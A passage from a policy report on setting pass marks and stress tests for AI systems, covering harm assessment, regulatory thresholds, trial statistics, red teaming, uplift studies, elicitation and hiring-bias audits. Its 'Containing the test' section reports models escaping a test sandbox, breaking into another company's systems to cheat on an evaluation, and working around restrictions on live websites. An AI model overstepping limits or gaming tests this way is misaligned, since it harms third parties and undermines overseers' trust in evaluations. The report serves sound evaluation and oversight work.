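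In the third part, assessors judge each possible harm by its scale (how serious it is for a person), its scope (how many people it reaches), its reversibility and its probability. The layout error affects few applicants, but it could keep each of them from getting a job. That harm is also hard to reverse, since rejected applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. The error should therefore get its own test, even though it would hardly change System B's average accuracy. The last part is a plan to prevent or reduce the harms and give victims a remedy, with a review when the system or its setting changes.

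HUDERIA helps to choose and rank scenarios but doesn't supply a pass mark. It can also be applied too late to inform the provider's tests. Under the AI Act, a public body that uses System B will have to assess the system's effects on rights before first use, but by then the provider has already finished testing and put the product on sale. A provider that wants to include scenarios from such an assessment in its own tests has to do one earlier, or collect its customers' assessments for the next version.

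### Choosing what to count

The measure that is easiest to record is often the wrong one. For example, the share of dangerous requests that Model A refuses doesn't measure how useful its answers would be to an attacker. A model that refuses 95% of them might give complete instructions in the other 5%, and a model that never refuses might give only useless answers. In the water-plant scenario, a better measure is whether the model's code works on the copy of the control software. This takes more work, because someone has to build the copy and run the code.

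Testers cannot carry out the final step of a biological weapons scenario, so they use substitutes. They may ask the model written questions, give it parts of the task, or compare how well people do with and without its help (a "human uplift" study). The pass mark should leave more room for error the further the substitute is from the real harm.

System B needs measures of error for individuals, such as how far an applicant falls in the ranking when the layout changes, and measures of difference between groups. Measures of fairness can conflict, so the provider should name the ones it will use before it sees any results. It should also write the scoring rules in advance. Otherwise, if two graders disagree about what counts as "useful help", the developer can side with the more lenient one.

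### A number from the regulator

China's current national standard for public chatbots and similar services, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), lists 31 types of unsafe content. Eight concern what it calls socialist core values, and range from inciting subversion of the state to promoting violence. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial wrongs such as leaking trade secrets, and seven the rights of others, including privacy. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, matter for services such as medical information. The assessment method uses three banks of questions:

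| Question bank | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions to test for unsafe content | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 types |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses at most 5% |

Testers check one sample of answers to the first bank by hand and another with keyword lists or classifying software, and the service has to reach 90% on both. The banks need updating at least once a month.

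With numbers like these, a company knows what standard it must meet, an official can compare two services, and nobody can lower the mark just before a launch. The third bank sensibly limits false refusals. It has to include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a service can't pass by refusing to discuss anything sensitive.

The 90% pass mark treats all failures alike, so a service can pass with 100 unsafe answers in 1,000, whatever they contain. That might be tolerable for mildly offensive remarks, but it would be absurd for instructions to make a nerve agent. An average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. The standard requires at least 50 questions on sex discrimination, but in a bank of 2,000, a service that failed all 50 would lose only 2.5 percentage points. None of the 31 types deals specifically with help for weapons or cyberattacks, or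 with loss of control.

The standard also fixes the number of questions but not their difficulty, so a provider that writes its own bank can make the test easier. The pass mark applies to the measured rate, so a service close to the mark can pass or fail by chance. A service whose true rate of unsafe answers was 11% would reach 90% safe answers on a random sample of 1,000 about one time in six.

### Tiers written by the developer

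Under the EU Code, the developer divides each systemic risk into tiers and decides what each tier requires. The tiers must be measurable and defined by what the model can do, and at least one must lie above the model's present level. The developer must describe the safeguards each tier requires and estimate when its models will reach the next tier. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria, after allowing a safety margin. The margin must allow for capabilities that testers failed to bring out, later improvements in the model, and users who get round the safeguards.

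The developer must settle all this in a written framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, considered this advance commitment critical because it stops providers from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. That seems slightly too strong, because the Code lets a developer update its framework later if it records how and why. The developer must then send the new version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. A late change like the one Campos described is therefore still possible, though an official would see it and could ask questions.

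Capability tiers suit risks that lack good statistics. A developer can measure whether its model solves 70% of a set of virology problems, but it can only guess how many attacks would follow. The developer also knows its model best and can add a tier within weeks when a new ability appears, whereas a legislature might need years.

The Code lets each company decide how much danger other people should accept, which is an obvious weakness. CSET noted that reviews of frontier developers had found that almost none had defined acceptable levels of risk, so the Code's requirement to define them was an advance. But a cautious company and a reckless one could both formally comply, unless the AI Office rejected the reckless one's justification.

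California's SB 53 likewise lets the developer set the thresholds, which can have several tiers. It doesn't forbid release above a threshold, but a developer that materially changes its published framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Under the EU Code, officials see the full framework, and the public gets at most a summary, under limited conditions. Californians can therefore criticise weak thresholds that might never be made public in Europe. The European regulator, however, has a firmer basis for acting on a weak threshold.

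### A general test of reasonableness

For high-risk systems such as System B, the AI Act requires the provider to reduce the residual risk to an acceptable level. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, connects this to the safety engineering principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, a company must keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The Act doesn't use that phrase but requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. This could be stricter, since a costly measure can still be feasible.

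The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) uses ALARP in its safety guidance for military projects. *SMP09. Risk Acceptance* requires, at minimum, that a risk meet the criteria for what is tolerable and be ALARP. It recommends agreeing early in a project on how to accept risks, with the contractor and any regulator involved. *SMP07. Risk and ALARP Evaluation* adds that the written justification must show a comprehensive search for possible measures and explain the choice between them. Under this approach, System B's provider would have to list the ways it could have narrowed a gap between men and women, with their costs and effects, and explain why it rejected some of them.

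This approach can require a company to do more after it has met the minimum. If a €20,000 change would halve System B's errors on unusual layouts, the provider would have to make it even if the system had already passed a numerical test. The approach's requirements also adapt as safeguards become cheaper, and they cover harms that no regulator thought to list.

Its vagueness, however, means that two careful companies can reach different conclusions, and neither will know who was right until a regulator or court decides. The uncertainty is greater for harms to rights. Teichmann observes that the Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable bias or intrusion on privacy, and that choosing one requires political and ethical judgment as well as technical analysis. Comparing costs is particularly awkward for discrimination, because if the remaining gap breaks equality law, the cost of closing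 it is generally no defence.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The first is "Missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The Committee argued that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. Similarly, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) asks governments to establish safety and robustness standards and to make government testing of the most advanced models compulsory before release. Microsoft also wants governments to build on practices already emerging in industry, which would give companies like Microsoft considerable influence over the standards.

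Requiring a definition of acceptable harm is easier than producing one. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) point out that nobody can reliably estimate the probability or severity of many emerging risks. There is little history to learn from, the models change quickly, and their behaviour in tests doesn't always predict their behaviour in use. They suggest that governments concentrate on making society less vulnerable and on limiting how far harm can spread.

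Their argument counts heavily against a legal limit on risk itself, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a catastrophe, because no one could show that a model met it. It counts less against a limit on test results, because a regulator can require that no more than a given share of disguised requests succeed without knowing how many attacks would follow. The exact figure would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are. A regulator could also combine methods. It could set numerical limits on failures that testers can count, let developers write tiers for new capabilities subject to its approval, and require further reductions in risk wherever they are cheap, much as the MOD combines a limit with ALARP.

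### How many trials

A pass mark such as "fails less than 1% of the time" means little without a required number of trials. Ten trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 25%.

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time, so the highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

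(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 trials and no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

A single failure changes the sum. The testers now need the highest rate that would produce no failures or one failure 5% of the time:

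(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

The solution is roughly p = 4.7/n, so the bound after 300 trials rises to about 1.6% and the system no longer meets a 1% mark.

| Failures | Upper bound after 300 trials | Trials needed to support "below 1%" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 299 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 473 |
| 2 | 2.1% | 628 |

If a system fails once in 300 trials, running another 173 and claiming a pass under the second row of the table if they are clean breaks the 95% guarantee, because the system gets two chances to pass. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would pass this two-step test about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. The testers should therefore fix the number of trials in advance, or write the second step into the plan and use slightly more trials.

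Good systems also often fail small tests. A system with a true failure rate of 0.2%, one-fifth of the maximum allowed, would still fail at least once in 300 trials about 45% of the time. A plan of 628 trials that allows two failures gives the same protection against accepting a bad system, but would reject this good one only about 13% of the time. A developer confident in its product therefore has a reason to pay for the longer test.

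These figures assume that the trials are independent and drawn from the kind of request the claim is about. Three hundred rewordings of ten basic tricks are closer to ten independent trials than to 300. The bound applies only to the pool of requests the testers sampled from, so it doesn't cover tricks missing from that pool.

### Sample pass marks for Model A and System B

Model A's developer can derive a pass mark from the water-plant scenario itself. Suppose it decides that an attacker who makes 20 attempts should have less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. If attempts are independent, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.26% (since 1 − 0.9974²⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the rule of three, the developer would need about 1,170 trials without a success to support that claim.

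The other figures below are equally invented, but each could go into a test plan as it stands.

| Product | Scenario | What testers count | Trials | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | Criminals seek code to attack a water plant | Code that works on a copy of the control software | 1,170 new disguised requests | No successes |
| Model A | A novice seeks help with a biological weapon | Expert-written laboratory problems solved, with safeguards off | 200 problems | Below 25%; otherwise no release until extra safeguards pass their own test |
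| Model A | Teachers and students ask legitimate questions about security and biology | False refusals | 1,000 harmless requests | At most 50 |
| System B | An applicant hides instructions in a CV | Applicants who rise more than five places in a list of 100 | 473 altered CVs | At most one |
| System B | A blind applicant's software produces an unusual layout | Applicants who fall off the shortlist when only the layout changes | 500 pairs of CVs | At most 15 |
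| System B | An employer draws up a shortlist from a mixed pool | Gap between the shares of equally qualified men and women shortlisted | 4,000 of each | At most 3 percentage points |

The 25% pass mark for biology includes a safety margin. The developer's experts thought the model would become dangerous at about 40%, and the developer subtracted 15 points in case its testers had not brought out the model's full ability. The pass mark for the gap between men and women also allows for error. With 4,000 applicants of each sex, chance could move the measured gap by about 2 points, so if the measured gap is 3 points, the true gap is probably no more than about 5.

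The plan should also limit retests, or at least require the developer to report all of them. A version of Model A with a true success rate of 0.26% has a 5% chance of passing the water-plant test by luck. If the developer ran the test ten times, with trivial changes to the model and new requests each time, the chance of passing at least once would be about 40%.

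## Stress testing general-purpose models for public-safety harms

Model A passes the biology test if it solves fewer than 25% of the laboratory problems with its safeguards switched off. Testers switch them off because a low score from the finished product could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon or that a filter blocked its answers. A filter protects people only until someone gets round it, or steals the model and runs it without one. The developer therefore needs to know what the model can do without safeguards before deciding how much the safeguards must achieve.

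Testers look for capabilities (what the model can do if someone wants it to) and propensities (what it tends to do unasked). The water-plant scenario concerns a capability, while a model that disables its own activity log to finish a job faster shows a propensity. Testers looking for loss of control have to measure both. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the methods the Code accepts include question sets, adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. These differ greatly in price and realism, and developers generally start with the cheapest.

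### Question sets

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, used to measure what a model knows and how well it reasons about written problems. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, contains questions about how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored higher on it than 94% of the expert virologists who answered questions in their own specialities.

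Writing good questions is the main expense. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that the virology test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a broader biology set, cost $2.9 million. Once a set exists, testers can run every new model on it within days.

Question sets used to be good for ruling out danger, because a model that knew less than a biologist was unlikely to replace one. Models now beat experts on most of the biology sets, and a high score is much harder to interpret. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, but a novice using the model might not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. The questions also don't test hands-on work. And some sets are no longer secret. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few participants found the full text of questions from two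 well-known sets online. A model trained on those web pages could score well from memory.

### Expert red teaming

Expert red teamers choose what to try as they go, rather than following a fixed list. For the water-plant scenario, Model A's developer might hire twelve specialists in industrial control systems, give each of them 50 hours with the unfiltered model, and ask them to get as far as they can. At $150 an hour, their time would cost $90,000. A specialist can see when one follow-up question would turn a wrong answer into a right one, or when the model has suggested an approach nobody had thought to test. In biology, the right people are scarcer, and some of the work needs security clearance.

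The specialists can prove that a failure exists, but they can't measure how common it is, because they look for weak points. Their results also depend heavily on who they are. The developer can roughly estimate how many failures they missed by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 20 distinct failures, the other finds 15, and 5 are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's failures. If its 15 are also a quarter of all the failures, the total is about 60. The teams have found 30 between them, so about half are still undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimated total is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy failures.

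### Automated search for failures

Programs can make far more attempts than people can. In an automated search, one model writes test situations, Model A responds, and another model scores the responses and passes the most promising situations to the next round. Automated search is particularly useful for studying propensities. If the developer wants to know when Model A ignores a restriction to finish a job, the program can vary the job, the restriction, the deadline and the available tools across 100,000 situations.

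The computing costs little compared with experts' time, but people still have to check the results. Suppose Model A ignores the restriction in 100 of the 100,000 situations. The scoring model correctly flags 90 of these, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the rest, or 999 situations. More than nine in ten flags are therefore false alarms, and checking all 1,089 at ten minutes each would take about 180 hours.

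An automated search finds only failures that the scoring model can recognise, so it might miss subtle sabotage that an experienced engineer would spot. It can also settle on one kind of failure and produce thousands of variations. The rate of 100 in 100,000 doesn't estimate how often Model A would misbehave in ordinary use, because the program chose situations to provoke misbehaviour.

### Tasks for agents in simulated environments

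An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. To test one, engineers build a copy of the environment where it could do harm and measure how far it gets. For Model A, they would copy the water plant's office network and control software, including realistic flaws.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), they compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per run, the oldest model, GPT-4o, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and the newest, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required no particular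 skill from the testers. In a separate seven-step attack on simulated industrial equipment, the newest models averaged fewer than two steps. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of the company attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Counting the steps a model completes gives an earlier warning than recording only whether the attack succeeded. Every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero on complete attacks, and the score would not have shown their steady progress.

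Such environments are expensive to build, and long runs use a lot of computing. They also usually have no security staff watching for intruders, which makes them easier than real targets in that respect, so a model that takes over the replica might set off an alarm within minutes at a real company. When a model fails, it may have run out of budget, or the testers may have given it a broken tool.

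### Trials with and without the model

A human uplift trial is the most direct way to find out whether a model helps people do something dangerous. Testers randomly choose which participants get the model, so any large difference between the two groups is probably due to the model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus is used in gene therapy and isn't known to cause disease. The researchers gave 77 participants internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff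 who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

This result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Hong and colleagues chose the size of the trial expecting about 19% of people to succeed without models and 40% with them, but the tasks were much harder than that. With nine successes in all, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut people's chances by three-quarters or multiplied them by more than two and a half. The researchers calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

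Hong and colleagues' other measures suggested that models gave a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, included no effect.

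The benefit was far larger for tasks done on a computer. Zhang and colleagues mostly used models of the same generation and gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four question sets that experts had also answered.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice from the models helps explain the difference, in addition to participants' lack of hands-on skill. They and a colleague went back through the laboratory participants' conversations and notebooks. In one task, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before they started work at the bench. This choice needed no manual skill, but the models often gave bad advice on it. According to the original records, 56 of the people with models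 had requested the right pieces and only 12 of them finished the task, a success rate of 21%. But many had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 had used pieces and a method that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41%.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If Model A's developer cited the 2025 trial today as proof that chatbots don't help novices in the laboratory, it would be relying on the failures of much weaker models.

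The trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a large question set, but time was the greater difficulty. METR notes that a team of four worked on the trial for over a year, and that developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. It proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests that developers run on every release are valid. This approach works only if a developer can tighten the safeguards after a bad result, so it doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't withdraw it.

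A trial's results depend on the participants as well as the model. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have interpreted one. A determined criminal with a year to practise might do better. A trial of novices is also weak evidence about trained scientists, who are harder to recruit but have fewer gaps for a model to fill. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic attack on paper. They averaged 0.64 out of 1 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, though graders judged no plan fully workable.

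As people use models for more of their work, it gets harder to find a comparison group that works without one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by comparing a new model with an older one. Participants had eight hours to speed up a model-training program, using either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. This is relevant to loss of control because faster AI research could leave people less time to notice problems. However, such a trial measures only the change between models, so each in a series of small increases could look acceptable.

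Nobody has established how much uplift is too much. Forecasters surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. This is informed opinion, but a developer could use it to justify a pass mark well below fivefold.

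### Elicitation

Any of these methods can make a model look weaker than it is if the testers don't bring out its full ability. Efforts to bring it out are called elicitation. In the water-plant test, the testers could write better instructions for Model A, connect it to software for examining code, give it more computing time, let it try again after a failure, or train it further on similar problems.

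Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, and concluded that the novices weren't getting the best help the models could give. A test with novices therefore can't replace a test of the model alone. A developer needs the first to judge what amateurs can do with the model today, and the second to judge what people could do once they learn to use it well.

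The effect of repeated attempts is the easiest part of elicitation to calculate. Suppose Model A produces working attack code in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A developer could truthfully report either figure for the same model, so a test result means little unless it states the number of attempts.

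The calculation assumes that every scenario is equally difficult. If the 5% is an average over easy and impossible scenarios, more attempts help less:

| Attempts | Every scenario succeeds 5% of the time | Half succeed 10% of the time, half never | One in twenty always succeeds, the rest never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 5% |

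Testers can find out which column is closest only by running each scenario many times. A thousand scenarios tried once each would give 5% in all three cases.

The realistic number of attempts also depends on whether the attacker can tell when one has worked. Two programmers with a copy of the control software can run 50 pieces of code and keep the one that works. A novice with 50 laboratory protocols might spend months finding the correct one. Allowing 50 attempts is therefore more realistic for a cyberattack than for a biological weapon.

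Developers have begun to report such choices. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records cyber tests with flexible token budgets and weapons tests scored by "pass@5", the share of problems solved at least once in five attempts. In the second column of the table, pass@5 would be 23%, far below the 92% someone could reach with more attempts.

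### What the Code requires of testers

The EU Code requires companies that sign it to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art, and it sets two minimum standards. Testers must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being tested. They must also test the model as customers will use it, with similar tools and surrounding software. If Model A's developer plans to sell it as a coding agent with a command line, testing it in a plain chat window isn't enough.

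The evaluation appendix, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also covers the conditions in which testers work:

- **Expertise.** Teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Suitable members might have a relevant doctorate, three years' work in the field, or a widely used evaluation method to their name.
- **Time.** At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
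- **Model version.** Teams must have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained to be helpful and never to refuse, if it exists.
- **Access.** Where appropriate, teams see the model's written reasoning and its internal calculations as well as its answers.

Teams must also have enough computing power to repeat long runs, and enough engineers to look for software bugs and refusals that lower the score. A refusal can easily look like ignorance. In one of their tests, Zhang and colleagues scored each refusal as zero, so the scores could understate what the models knew. The developer's report to the AI Office must include five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, and officials can ask for more, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. If two of the five samples from a knowledge test were refusals, an official would have good reason to ask for a rerun.

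These standards are considerably higher than earlier practice. In July 2025, CSET cited a review in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to biological or cyber terrorism. The Code also generally requires testing by independent outsiders, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is long enough to run existing tests, but hardly long enough to design, debug and repeat a new one.

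Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. With "black-box" access, testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word. "White-box" access lets testers examine everything and train the model further. Deeper access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also gives more people the means to steal the developer's methods or misuse an unprotected model. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage this risk with technical controls and practices from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised document rooms.

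The Code requires "adequate" access and gives 20 business days as an example, not a fixed minimum, so what counts as adequate is open to dispute. The laboratory trial lasted twice that long, so a developer that wanted such a trial before release would have to start planning it long before the model was ready.

### Containing the test

A good test of dangerous capabilities uses the version of a model with the fewest safeguards, gives it tools, and encourages it to act as harmfully as it can. The more effectively a test draws out these capabilities, the more harm it could do if it reached the outside world. In 2026, tests at two of the largest developers did reach the outside world.

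In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had escaped from a secure test environment. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Stan calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems.

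The models escaped without a human attacker or a harmful instruction; a test they could pass more easily by cheating was enough. The escape also made the score unreliable, since a score obtained with stolen answers doesn't show whether a model can solve the problems. Testers had to examine what the models had done, because the score alone would not have shown the much more important finding that the models could break into a real company.

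Anthropic's incidents were less dramatic but more numerous. On 9 October 2026, the company reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to press reports.

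Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This removes the most obvious way for a model to reach third-party websites during a test, but it also makes the tests less realistic. Many useful tasks involve looking things up, filling in forms or downloading software, so testers now have to build copies of the sites a model would visit. A poor copy can cause a capable model to fail or reveal that it is being tested.

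The Code already lists sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) among the measures that protect a model from theft or escape, and OpenAI's models were in one. A developer testing whether a model can break into computer systems should assume that it may be able to, and should not rely on a single barrier. For the water-plant test, Model A's developer could run the replica on machines with no outside network connection, use passwords that open nothing else, and have a staff member who can stop the run watch the activity log. Someone should also read the complete logs within a day or two, because a tester who finds a stray message two months later can do little for the people who received it.

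## Stress testing AI systems for human-rights harms

Tests for human-rights harms are usually safer to run than tests of cyberattack or weapons skills, because System B is unlikely to escape its test environment and cause harm. But people disagree more about the results. Model A plainly fails its test if it takes over the replica of the water plant, but if System B shortlists fewer women than men, its provider may reply that the sample was too small, that the women applied for more competitive jobs, or that the tool is fair by another measure. Any of these replies could be correct, so testers have to check them.

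### Selection rates and the impact ratio

Testers usually start with the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants that the tool puts forward. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the rule isn't the legal standard for discrimination, and that the agency enforcing civil rights law in the workplace calls it "merely a rule of thumb".

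Suppose 1,000 men and 300 women apply for jobs through System B, and it selects 400 of the men and 90 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio is 0.75 and misses the four-fifths mark. With only 300 women, however, chance could have moved the ratio a good deal. Statisticians normally work with the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is about

√((1 − 0.4)/400 + (1 − 0.3)/90) ≈ 0.096.

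The 95% interval stretches 1.96 standard errors either side. Converted back to a ratio, it runs from about 0.62 to 0.91.

The interval excludes 1, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. But it includes 0.8, so the testers can't be sure that the true ratio is below 0.8. If the ratio stayed at 0.75, they would need about 8.6 times as many applicants, roughly 11,000, before the interval excluded 0.8.

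Meanwhile, the testers should look for the cause, starting with the separate vacancies. The same totals could come from these two:

| Vacancy | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse supervisor | 360 of 800 (45%) | 45 of 100 (45%) | 1.00 |
| Data analyst | 40 of 200 (20%) | 45 of 200 (22.5%) | 1.13 |
| Both together | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 0.75 |

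In this case women do at least as well as men in each competition, and the overall gap arises because most of the women applied for the job that was harder to get. Pooling the results can also hide a gap if the tool favours men for one job and women for another.

If the gap persists within each vacancy, the testers should make two versions of each of several hundred CVs, differing only in signs of the applicant's sex, such as a first name or membership of a women's football team. If the women's versions consistently rank lower, System B is reacting to sex itself. If they don't, it may be penalising something more common among women, such as a career break, which can still be unlawful unless the employer can justify it. The provider can then remove that factor, measure how much accuracy System B loses, and repeat the test on new applicants. System B's test plan allowed a gap of at most three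 percentage points between equally qualified men and women, so an unexplained gap of ten points should delay its release.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits that report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the city was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law sets no passing score for the ratios. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) notes that the law also doesn't require employers to act on a disparity that an audit reveals, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

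For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 of them and the required notices to applicants from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer has no such tool or is ignoring the law. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, quoted the journalist Hilke Schellmann, who called the law "absolutely toothless" and blamed the wide discretion it gives employers.

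Gerchick and colleagues found 116 published audits by November 2024, and 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so comparing only men with women would have missed them.

However, 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all x applicants with missing data belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either none or all of them:

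selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x).

If another 200 of System B's applicants had not stated their sex, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 90/500 (18%) to 290/500 (58%). The men's rate is 40%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.45, though such extremes are unlikely. In the real audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the extreme case, but only 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest. Even 28% is high enough to make a clean audit doubtful.

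The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. When real data are scarce, auditors can use test data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits based on randomly generated scores, which can't reveal anything about the tool.

The legally required audit can also miss disparities in ranking tools like System B, because for tools that give scores it compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The audit would show a perfect ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's. Testers should measure selection rates at the cutoff employers actually use.

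In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) criticize the audit requirements, even though their company sells auditing software. They describe problems with the data, the groups covered and the metrics.

In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also found that 75% of their test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department.

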